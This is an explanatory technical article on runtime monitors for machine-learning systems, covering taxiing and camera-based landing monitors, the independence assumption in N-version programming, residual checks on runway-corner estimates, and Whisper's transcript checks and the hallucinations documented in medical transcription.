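### A similar system at NASA

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) studies another network that keeps an unmanned aircraft on the centreline. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the line). All tests ran in the flight simulator X-Plane, where each trip down the runway took about three minutes.

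Each run took three minutes, so testing every combination of starting position, light and camera fault would have taken far too long. He and Schumann used a statistical model that predicts from earlier runs the conditions in which the system is safe, then picks the most informative next run, often near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They used the results to set many of the monitor's thresholds.

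The system performed satisfactorily in the morning and best around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 p.m. The network had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that caused the network to make errors. Cofer's team had created almost the same fault on purpose, but this one appeared in a fully trained network that the designers had handed over for analysis.

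The remedy was a range check on the time of day, which permits operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The check is crude but reliably avoids the afternoon failures. It still allows operation during half an hour when performance is already falling, and it cannot detect a dark morning.

The clock rule is one of 28 conditions that the monitor checks, typically once a second. Some apply to the network's outputs, which must stay within limits and should not jump or freeze. Others detect weaving from side to side, or a camera image that is too dark, too bright or partly blocked. One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft is well to the right of the line and keeps pointing farther right for more than 10 seconds.

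During a 10-second wait, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s and an angle of 5 degrees would drift another 4.4 metres. But He and Schumann found that the rules caused too many false alarms unless they tolerated short interruptions. Whether the drift is acceptable depends on how far from the centreline counts as failure. In the time-of-day tests, they allowed the aircraft to stray up to 40 feet, or about 12 metres. For another taxiing system, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) sets the limit at 2 metres, so a 10-second wait would be too long.

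He and Schumann also changed the fallback. When the active network is unsuitable, their monitor first looks for a suitable one, and switches to the conventional backup only if it finds none. Of their two networks, the first performed better overall but failed when a patch of dirt was in certain positions on the camera lens. The second was less accurate but also less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor selects it when dirt covers one of those positions.

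Every switch needs a rule to prevent chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. In an example from a 2023 version of the paper, He and Schumann allow a switch to the second network only if it is after 11 a.m., the image has been continuously blurred for 10 seconds, and that network has been inactive for the previous 20 seconds.

This design keeps the aircraft moving more often than an immediate stop would, but the trusted monitor now approves an untrusted network based on earlier simulations, so its choice is only as good as those simulations. The results show where each network fails, which a designer needs to know to write the rules. They do not include the share of failures that the finished monitor catches or its false-alarm rate.

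### How often two channels fail together

Both taxiing systems rely on having a second opinion, and a second opinion is most valuable if it goes wrong at different times from the first. Engineers are often tempted to assume that it does. Suppose a network and its monitor each fail once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both fail together in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 cases.

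But suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as low sun. Then both fail together in about

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000 cases.

The two channels fail together a hundred times more often than in the first calculation, even though neither channel has become worse. Improving each channel separately would hardly help. If the designers made all the unshared failures ten times rarer, the two channels would still fail together about once in 10,000 cases. To keep the joint rate below 2 in a million, the designers would have to ensure that no more than about one failure in 1,000 is shared.

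The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate programmers each write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side and the system uses the majority output, so two correct versions override one faulty one.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), collected 27 versions of a program, written independently by programmers at two universities. They ran a million tests on each version, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that any estimate of the reliability of multi-version programming must account for dependent errors.

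Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested one specific hypothesis, that the versions fail independently. This is a fair defence, but it also limits what follows from the result. Three versions can still be more reliable than one, but the experiment undermines multiplying their failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent. It also concerned a single programming problem, so the overlap in failures could be quite different for a neural network and a GPS receiver.

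Failures should overlap less in Cofer's system than among the 27 programs, which had the same inputs and specification. A GPS receiver does not use the camera, so low sun cannot mislead it. The computer-vision monitor is more exposed to shared failures, and He and Schumann's two networks probably are too, since both interpret images for the same purpose. However, the two networks react differently to dirt, so they do not share every weakness.

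Testing can reveal a large overlap but can hardly rule out a tiny one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems need. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 340,000 years.

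The question is topical again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. If one model writes them all, they may well share more mistakes than the versions by Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

Engineers should measure how often a monitor fails when the model it monitors has already failed. In the example with shared causes, the monitor fails in 0.1% of all cases but in about 10% of the cases where the network is wrong. A test on ordinary images would mostly measure the 0.1% rate. To measure the 10% rate, engineers have to collect images that fool the network, such as those with the afternoon shadows, and run the monitor on them.

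## Camera-based landing: four kinds of check and what they cost

A camera-based landing system has to find the runway in the picture before it can work out where the aircraft is. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway and added three monitors. They counted how many errors each monitor caught and how many correct results it rejected.

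The network is a small version of YOLOv5, a common object detector, and it draws a rectangle around the runway. It was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway, or if the drawn and true rectangles overlap by less than 70% of the total area they cover. This threshold is strict, because a rectangle of the right size fails if it is too far to one side by 18% of its width. The network got 20.2% of the test images wrong.

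### Outside the design, unlike the training data, or simply wrong

Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each of the three reasons to reject an input. An aircraft that approaches far too steeply is outside the operational design domain (ODD). A runway in strange orange light could be out-of-distribution (OOD) even on a perfect approach. An image that this particular network gets wrong is out-of-model-scope (OMS).

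Often one of these reasons applies to an image and another doesn't. The network may handle the steep approach correctly, and it may miss a runway in an image that looks like hundreds of its training images. Only OMS depends on the network itself, so two networks with the same ODD and the same training data will usually have different OMS images.

No monitor can test for OMS directly in flight, because that would require the correct answer. An OMS monitor therefore checks the network's hidden layers or output for signs of error. Dario and colleagues want OOD monitors to use only the image and other input data. Odd values inside a network can come from an odd image or from the network's misreading of a normal one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. By this rule, many published methods called OOD detection are OMS monitors.

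### Limits, image properties and boxes

The ODD monitor consists of six range checks on the aircraft's position and attitude. In flight, satellite navigation and inertial sensors could supply the values.

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | 2.2 to 3.8 degrees |
| Sideways angle of the approach path | Up to 4 degrees either way |
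| Roll | Up to 10 degrees either way |
| Pitch | 0 to 8 degrees nose down |
| Yaw | Up to 10 degrees either way |

The position limits form a cone that narrows towards the runway. The aircraft may be up to about 390 metres to either side at 3 nautical miles out, but only about 10 metres at the near end, 150 metres out. The written ODD also requires clear daylight and good weather, but the monitor does not check these conditions because the image collection has no weather data.

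The OOD monitor measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the spread of each property in the training images and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property is beyond its cut-off. Even with a 1% cut at both ends of all four curves, it should reject at most about 8% of images that resemble the training set. It rejected 19% of the ordinary test images, probably because 22 runways are too few to represent the other 79.

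The OMS monitor uses "boxes", which are range checks on neurons close to the output. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) developed them in *Outside the Box* to recognise kinds of object that a network had never learned. In their toy example with two neurons, the training images of one class produce values between 0 and 0.04 in the first neuron and between 0.27 and 0.39 in the second. These limits form a rectangle, so the monitor accepts a new image of that class if it gives 0.03 and 0.35, which lies inside, but raises an alarm if it gives 0.20 and 0.35. For a layer with 84 neurons, the box has 84 dimensions.

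The check takes under a millisecond per image on a laptop, but a box contains a lot of empty space. In the toy example, the point (0.04, 0.39) passes although no training image came near that corner. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the empty space by sorting the training values into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each. They can also enlarge the boxes by a few per cent, which leads to fewer false alarms but more misses.

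For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues drew boxes only around the values behind correct detections. A new value inside a box is therefore similar to one from a correct detection, which suggests but does not guarantee that the new detection is also correct.

### Counting gains and costs

The experiment uses three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Dario and colleagues simplify them to shares of all images:

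- safety gain = wrong results that the monitor rejects / all images
- residual hazard = wrong results that the monitor accepts / all images
- availability cost = correct results that the monitor rejects / all images

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate without monitors. All three measures have the same denominator, so one can add and subtract them, unlike a miss rate and a false-alarm rate.

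The first three columns of figures below are from the experiment and are percentages of all images. The last two are calculated from them.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images | Safety gain from rejecting as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 | 3.9 |
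| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 2.1 |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 | 5.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors catch 9.7 of the 20.2 points of error, or nearly half, but they reject 40.8% of all images, and most of the rejected results are correct. Among the images they accept, the error rate is 10.5 / 59.2, or 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% without any monitor. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would catch 8.2 points of error on average.

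Most of the advantage over random rejection comes from checking the boxes. The OMS monitor caught errors in about 41 more images than random rejection would have, the ODD monitor in about 10 more and the OOD monitor in about 5 more. The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The combined safety gain comes close to the sum of the separate gains, which Dario and colleagues stress as evidence that the monitors complement each other. Monitors that reject images at random would show the same pattern, because they would mostly reject different images. The last two rows of the table give a more informative comparison. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two rejects another 13.1% of all images, and about 17.6% of those are errors, the same rate as among the images it does not reject.

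The ODD monitor enforces the conditions for which the designers have evidence. They never claimed that the system could handle images from outside the cone, so rejecting those images arguably loses nothing. Among images inside the cone, the error rate starts at 19.6%. The OMS monitor lowers it to 17.6% by rejecting 9% of the images. Adding the OOD monitor raises the share rejected to 26% without lowering the error rate further.

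### The errors that a simpler rule would catch

A much cruder check might have beaten all three monitors. Dario and colleagues report a precision of 86.9% and a recall of 78.1%, so 86.9% of the network's rectangles were right and it found 78.1% of the runways. It must have drawn about 90 rectangles per 100 images (78.1 / 0.869), which leaves at least 10 images in every 100 with no rectangle at all. Each image contains a runway, so an empty result is always wrong. The rule would be:

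*Raise an alarm if the network finds no runway.*

On this test it would have caught about 10 points of error, roughly as many as the three monitors together, with no false alarms. The estimate is rough because the published figures may come from slightly different settings. With one runway per image, a recall of 78.1% implies at least 21.9% wrong images, not 20.2%. Even so, the box monitor cannot already have been catching these 10 points, because it caught only 4 in total. It checks the internal values behind a detection, so it has nothing to check when there is no detection.

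In flight, the rule would need the ODD monitor to confirm that a runway should be in view. Empty results are also less dangerous than misplaced rectangles, because the autopilot can detect that it has no position, whereas a misplaced rectangle gives it a false one.

### From single images to whole journeys

The camera takes many images during an approach, and the effect of false alarms depends on what happens after each one. The box monitor flags 8.3% of correct images (6.6 / 79.8). If the pilot had to break off the approach at the first alarm, and alarms were independent, 58% of flawless ten-image approaches would end in a go-around. Successive images resemble each other, so real alarms would cluster and the share would be lower, but a designer would still want a rule that requires several alarms before a go-around.

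Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to measure how results on single images differ from results over whole journeys. In the simulated scene, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes when its detector detects someone in the danger zone. The monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or if detected objects appear more suddenly than is plausible. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sensor noise.

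| Judged by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 18.7 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Accidents and driving time | 7.5 | 7.5 | 80.0 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors in individual images with little downside. On the road, it prevented half of the accidents but also eliminated most of the driving, because a single false alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. Many of the errors it caught would not have hurt anyone.

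False alarms can also be unsafe. In another of their experiments, a drone that has lost its position looks for a place to make an emergency landing, and a monitor re-examines the candidates at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects a good place, the next one may be worse. If it rejects all of them, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed 80.5 points of hazard and left 19.5 when judged on each candidate separately, but removed 10.8 and left 21.2 when judged on where the drone came down.

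### Fog, blur and noise

For a second test, Dario and colleagues degraded the same 2,212 runway images in five ways at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the degradation. At the highest level of random noise, the network got 81.6% of the images wrong. The OOD monitor rejected every image, so it caught all the errors but also rejected the 18.4% that the network had got right.

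This is a sensible response to a camera that has practically failed, but it doesn't show any skill at telling errors from correct results. Other degradations make this clearer:

| Degradation | Images the network gets wrong | Images the OOD monitor rejects | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, highest level | 81.6% | 100% | 81.6 |
| Fog, highest level | 29.3% | 94.7% | 28.1 |
| Frosted blur, middle level | 38.6% | 19.4% | 6.0 |

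The monitor shut the system down in fog, although the network was still correct on 7 in 10 images. It let most of the frosted images through, although the network did worse on them. On the frosted images, it caught 7.5 points fewer errors than random rejection would have. Frosting apparently harms the network's performance without much changing brightness, saturation, entropy or edges.

The box monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, did badly here. At the highest noise level it rejected 13.2% of the images and caught 4.7 points of error, where random rejection would have caught 10.8. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the network's internal values is affected by the same disturbances as the network. Another likely reason is that in heavy noise the network probably finds no runway in many images, and the monitor checks only the detections that remain.

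They conclude that the OOD monitor should run first and remove the clearly abnormal images, so that the OMS monitor can make finer decisions about the rest. They also say that these monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Some of the same researchers had already argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) that much of the field was working on the wrong problem. They pointed out that a safety monitor should reject wrong answers, while most studies test whether it rejects unusual inputs. Researchers had adopted detecting unusual inputs as a substitute for detecting wrong answers, assuming that a network is right on inputs like its training data and wrong on all others.

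One objection is that nobody can say where "unusual" begins. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell by about 13%, but it still got more than 80% of them right, so it is unclear whether those photographs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). It is much easier to tell whether the classifier was wrong about a particular photograph, at least in a laboratory where someone has labelled them.

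The main objection is that the substitute fails even with a perfect OOD detector. Guérin and colleagues tested this by simulating one, which was possible because they knew which of their test images were unusual. They paired each of three ordinary image collections with nine kinds of unusual images and tested every pairing on two networks, for 54 scenarios. The unusual images showed unfamiliar objects, had changes such as blur, or had been manipulated to fool the network.

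The perfect detector did best with unfamiliar objects, where every alarm was justified because the network had no correct label to give. It still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these scenarios, all of them on ordinary images. With blurred or manipulated images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

Testing on the substitute task can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six methods on both tasks and found that the rankings differed between them. The box monitor caught the largest share of the network's errors but did not stand out at detecting unusual images.

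Their remedy for box monitors is to leave out the training images that the network gets wrong, as Dario and colleagues later did. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but a single stray value can stretch a box. Across the 54 scenarios, leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at 68%.

### Why reject unusual images anyway

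The argument of Guérin and colleagues is convincing as a rule for testing monitors, but less convincing as a reason to do without OOD monitors, because detecting errors directly also works poorly. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) set their monitors to accept 90% of the correct results on ordinary images. With small photographs of animals and vehicles, an existing monitor caught 10.8% of the errors on ordinary images, about as many as rejecting images at random would catch. Their improved version, which combines clusters like those of the box method with the typical range of each neuron, caught 21.7%, and on traffic signs it caught 49.9%. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls monitoring a network's internal features a remaining "critical gap", and these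 figures support that.

Hashemi and colleagues agree that detecting errors is the real goal, but they still consider OOD detection a useful substitute. The best argument for it is that test results apply only to the conditions tested. A test on 2,212 clear images measures how often the network fails on clear images. If frost covers the lens, the 20.2% no longer applies, and neither does anything the designers measured about the OMS monitor. The network may still perform fairly well, as it did in fog, but the designers have no grounds to assume that before the flight.

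Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for abnormal images on this precautionary principle, since such images are relatively rare. That argument is weaker at airports where fog is common, because a monitor that rejects 95% of foggy images makes the system useless on many mornings. However, the written ODD already excludes fog, so an operator who follows it would not use the system on those mornings anyway. Checking a weather report could enforce that condition more predictably than measuring colour saturation.

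The principle also depends on having a fallback that works in the same conditions. A pilot with good instruments can take over in fog, but if a drone's only other option is a parachute, rejecting a strange but readable image may be more dangerous than using it.

### The disagreement left over among runway corners

The fourth check comes from satellite navigation and needs no examples of normal images. A satellite receiver solves for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs four satellites. A fifth satellite provides an extra measurement, and if one of the five then sends bad data, usually no position fits them all. Aviation has long used this check, which is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

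In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, a team from Stanford University and Airbus applied the idea to runway corners. Their network marks the four corners in the image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate, an estimate of how far off that coordinate may be. The four corners have eight coordinates, two more than are needed to solve for the aircraft's six unknowns (three for position and three for attitude).

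For this check, the software first uses the runway's known dimensions to find the position and attitude that best fit the eight coordinates. It then calculates where the corners would appear from there, and raises an alarm if these points differ too much from the network's marks.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, a follow-up from the same group, write the mismatch as

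r = (I − HH†) z

Here z lists the eight differences between the network's marks and the calculated points, each divided by its standard deviation. The matrix H describes how the eight coordinates shift when the aircraft moves or turns slightly, and its pseudo-inverse H† converts a shift of the coordinates back into the best-fitting movement. HH†z is therefore the part of the differences that some movement of the aircraft could explain. Subtracting it from z (the identity matrix I leaves z unchanged) gives r, the part that no movement can explain.

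The monitor adds up the squares of the eight entries of r. If the network's errors follow bell curves of the stated widths, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, so it exceeds a threshold T with probability e^(−T/2). Setting this probability to one in 1,000 gives T = 13.8.

This method is unusually straightforward because the designer chooses a false-alarm rate and calculates the threshold from it. A rate of one in 1,000 may still be too high, since the team's networks process at least 30 images per second on a laptop, which would mean a false alarm about every half minute on average. Lowering the rate to one in a million would require a threshold of 27.6, which would let larger errors through.

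The false-alarm rate also depends on how accurate the standard deviations are. The team found theirs slightly too small and suggested increasing them by about 20%. Without that correction, the threshold of 13.8 would produce about 8 false alarms per 1,000 images instead of one.

### How large an error has to be

The fit hides much of an error because the eight coordinates span eight dimensions and r has only two. On average over the coordinates, a quarter of the squared error remains in r. The software absorbs the rest by slightly misestimating the aircraft's position. If the standard deviation is one pixel, which is typical of this network, an error in a single coordinate with this average share has to reach about 7 pixels before the expected sum exceeds 13.8.

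The team tested the check using a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close, perhaps because a marking looked like the end. They recalculated the mismatch for their validation images as if the network had made this mistake in every one, and compared the results with those for its real predictions. The mismatches for the real predictions closely followed the theoretical chi-square curve, and those for the artificial mistakes were clearly separated from them.

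This is a good result for gross errors, and it supports the formula for ordinary images. However, the team show the separation in a graph and give no detection rate. An error of 184 metres is also very large, and a 20-metre error would be a harder and more informative test.

The images come from LARD, the public collection that Dario and colleagues also used, but the networks and tasks are different. The designed false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 is therefore not comparable with the 39% of correct results that the three other monitors together rejected.

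### Errors that agree with each other

The residual check cannot detect an error that looks like a movement of the aircraft. If the network marks all four corners a little too far to the left, the marks still match a runway seen from an aircraft pointing slightly more to the right. The fit is excellent, so r stays close to zero even though the estimated position or attitude is wrong. The Stanford team notes that the check gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated.

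Such errors are plausible because all eight coordinates come from one network and one image, whereas satellites at least have separate clocks. If the network marked the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, its output would pass the check. The ODD monitor could catch that mistake by comparing the result with satellite navigation, which is a reason to use the check and the monitor together.

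Bruvik and colleagues work out how many bad corners the check can handle. The corners that remain must be enough to determine the aircraft's position and attitude by themselves, so the largest number of faulty corners is

number of corners − (number of unknowns / 2)

With four corners and six unknowns, the check is guaranteed to detect an error in only one corner. If two corners are wrong, some combinations of errors will always leave r unchanged. The misplaced far end moved two corners, so although the check detected that mistake, it isn't guaranteed to detect every mistake of that kind.

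Designers can improve the check by marking more points, such as the painted runway threshold markings, or by taking the aircraft's attitude from other instruments. The second option leaves only three unknowns, so the check has five degrees of freedom and can handle two bad corners. Its alarm threshold must then be 20.5 to keep the same false-alarm rate.

Because some errors will always get through, Bruvik and colleagues also calculate how much harm they could do. The result is a protection level, a limit that the position error should stay within, up to a small agreed probability, even if the check has missed a fault:

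protection level = g × λ + k × σ

The first term covers an undetected fault, where λ is the largest mismatch the check could plausibly miss and g is the position error that the worst possible fault causes per unit of mismatch. The second term covers ordinary inaccuracy, where σ is the standard deviation of the position and k depends on the agreed probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 2 metres, λ is 7, k is 5 and σ is 1 metre. The protection level is then 19 metres. If the aircraft can tolerate an error of 25 metres at this point in the approach, the system may continue. If it can tolerate only 15 metres, the software declares the camera unavailable and the crew uses other instruments, even though the check has found nothing wrong. All the other monitors in the experiment let the system continue if they find nothing wrong.

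The calculation also needs the probability that the network gets a corner badly wrong. Decades of records supply the equivalent for satellites, but nobody has such records for runway networks. Bruvik and colleagues therefore assume a single probability for every corner and treat the corners as independent. The misplaced far end is a counterexample to independence, because it moved two corners together.

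## Whisper speech recognition: numerical limits on transcripts

OpenAI released the speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022, along with code that runs it and applies three range checks to each segment of transcript. The checks work well against repetitive text but usually miss fluent sentences that nobody spoke. These invented sentences became a public issue in 2024, when hospitals were already using Whisper-based tools to write up consultations.

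Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. Its decoder writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the sound and the text so far. If a window contains only music or room noise, the sound provides little evidence, and the decoder tends to produce whatever text is plausible.

### The three limits

| Check | What the code calculates | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
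| Compression ratio | Length of the text divided by its length after compression | Fails above 2.4 |
| Average log-probability | Mean logarithm of the probabilities the decoder gave to the tokens it chose | Fails below −1.0 |
| No-speech probability | Probability of a special marker for a window without speech | Above 0.6 counts as silence, but only if the average log-probability is also below −1.0 |

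OpenAI's 2022 Whisper paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, gives these limits, and Mintlify lists the same defaults for a newer version of the code. The no-speech check has two conditions because OpenAI found that the no-speech probability alone did not reliably identify silence.

An average log-probability of −1.0 means that the decoder gave its chosen tokens a typical probability of 37%. OpenAI's documentation page *Create transcription* includes a sentence about a beach with an average of −0.29, or about 75% per token.

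The compression check detects loops because compression software stores a repeated phrase only once. Suppose the decoder writes "Thank you for watching." over background music. The formula in Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* gives a ratio of about 0.7, because compressing such a short text makes it slightly longer. The ratio rises to about 2.0 for three copies in a row, which pass the check, and to about 2.7 for four, which fail. Ten copies give about 7.

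This check cannot distinguish an invented sentence from ordinary text if the sentence does not repeat itself. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a recording in which someone said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". One transcript added instructions for combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. That transcript's compression ratio is about 1, far below the limit.

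The average log-probability can miss such a sentence too. Suppose the decoder gives the first invented token a probability of 5% and each of the next nine 90%, because they follow naturally from the first. The average is

(ln 0.05 + 9 × ln 0.9) / 10 = −0.39,

which is well within the limit. The no-speech check then cannot remove the sentence either, even if the no-speech probability is 95%, because it requires a low average as well. It also produces one value for the whole window, so it is poorly suited to a long pause in the middle of speech.

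### Trying again with more randomness

Whisper first transcribes the audio at temperature 0, which favours the most probable text. Temperature controls how randomly the decoder picks tokens. If the compression ratio or the average log-probability fails its check, the code transcribes the same audio again at 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0, stopping at the first result that passes. Randomness helps because a loop consists of very probable tokens, and one unlikely choice can break it.

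If all six attempts fail, the code returns the last one, which is the most random. A recovery block from the 1970s would report an error instead. Whisper's code saves the temperature and the three values with each segment, as the copy published by My Interview Practice shows, but the plain transcript contains no warning.

In OpenAI's tests on long recordings, adding the retry left the average word error rate unchanged at 10.6%, and adding the no-speech check lowered it to 10.2%. The retry can help more than this on a bad recording. When the GDELT Project turned the retry off for a television broadcast, repeated text replaced more than half of the transcript. In a discussion that GDELT quotes, Whisper's creators acknowledged that later attempts are less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct.

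The checks could also interfere with each other. In an older version of the code, a high no-speech probability cancelled the retry even when the text was repetitive. A later step kept the text if its average log-probability was high, as it often is for repetitive text. Repetitive text transcribed from background music could therefore fail the compression check and still end up in the transcript. OpenAI's correction, shown in SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, cancels the retry only if the no-speech probability is high and the average log-probability is low.

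### Careless Whisper

Koenecke and colleagues measured how often invented text appeared in Whisper's transcripts. They used nearly 40 hours of English interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with and without aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke). They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper in April and May 2023.

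The researchers used a consistency check to find invented text, which often changes from one run to the next. They looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript. Manual review confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the check would have missed invented text that was identical in both runs.

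Researchers judged 38% of the 312 Whisper transcripts that contained invented text to be harmful. Some included violence or sexual innuendo, and others added false names, relationships or health conditions. A third group included phrases typical of online videos, such as thanking viewers or directing them to websites.

The variation between runs is puzzling, since temperature 0 should give nearly the same text every time. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that Whisper relied too heavily on language modelling, but Whisper's creators say the output varies when a failed check triggers the retry. If the hosted service used the same procedure as the public code, the checks may have correctly flagged many of these segments, and the retry may then have produced invented text again.

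Inventions occurred in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference, because 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In the study's statistical model, that difference in silence alone raises the odds of an invention by about 28%. But pauses are far from a complete explanation, because within the aphasia group the silent share was only slightly higher in segments with inventions (42.4%) than in the rest (40.6%).

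When the team reran the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of them. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented none on the same segments. The comparison favours the rivals because the researchers chose these segments for Whisper's failures and did not look for segments on which the other services fail.

### Transcripts in medical records

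A rate of 1.4% per sentence can affect most long recordings. If inventions were independent and equally likely in every segment, a consultation of 100 segments, or roughly 17 minutes, would have a 76% chance of containing at least one.

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to transcribe and summarise consultations. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". The article, *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), also mentions a developer who found invented text in nearly every one of 26,000 transcripts. These accounts show that the problem was widespread, but they don't give an error rate for Nabla's tool. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the article and the study are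 not fully independent.

Nabla's tool erased the original audio for what the company called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Nabla (2024) replied two days later that it had trained its own Whisper-based model on 7,000 hours of medical recordings. Its software splits each draft note into single facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and the patient's context. The clinician reviews the note shortly after the visit. Nabla said that storing all recordings by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, but that clinicians could store a recording if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed.

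In a second post, Nabla (2024) reported that its model had invented nothing on the 187 segments from *Careless Whisper*. This is good evidence that retraining removed those particular failures. But the five rival services also had perfect scores, and the segments come from research interviews, not medical visits.

Nabla's check of the note against the transcript can catch errors the software makes while writing the note, but not errors in the transcript itself. If the speech model invents a penicillin allergy, the note will list the allergy and match the transcript. Only the recording or someone's memory of the visit can show that nobody mentioned it, and clinicians forget details over time.

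Deleting the audio also makes it impossible to measure how many invented passages the reviewers missed. Nabla said in its first reply that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue in 9 million visits, but users can only report what they notice. A better detector developed later could not check old visits either. Keeping the audio until the clinician approves the note would help with the first review while limiting the privacy risk, but the audio would be gone if someone questioned the record a year later.

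AI scribes continue to introduce errors into medical records. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient organisation Healthwatch England found such errors, and that none of the 27 AI scribes in use was regulated as a medical device. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient whose medical letter contained an invented claim of drug use. Neither report establishes that Whisper was involved.

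### Better ways to detect inventions

Most of the invented text that gets past Whisper's built-in checks is not repetitive. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark any transcribed words with no basis in the audio. The researchers deliberately chose hard clips, on which seven speech models disagreed. With its default settings, Whisper large-v3 invented text in 23.8% of the clips but produced repetitive loops in only 0.5%.

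Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, used these clips to test whether Whisper's three values can identify inventions. A simple classifier based on the values had an F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of inventions caught), of 23.6%. Judging by the study's other results, about 15% of the test clips contained inventions, so flagging every clip would have scored about 27%. A different threshold might improve the classifier, but the three values seem to be of little use for detecting inventions in real speech.

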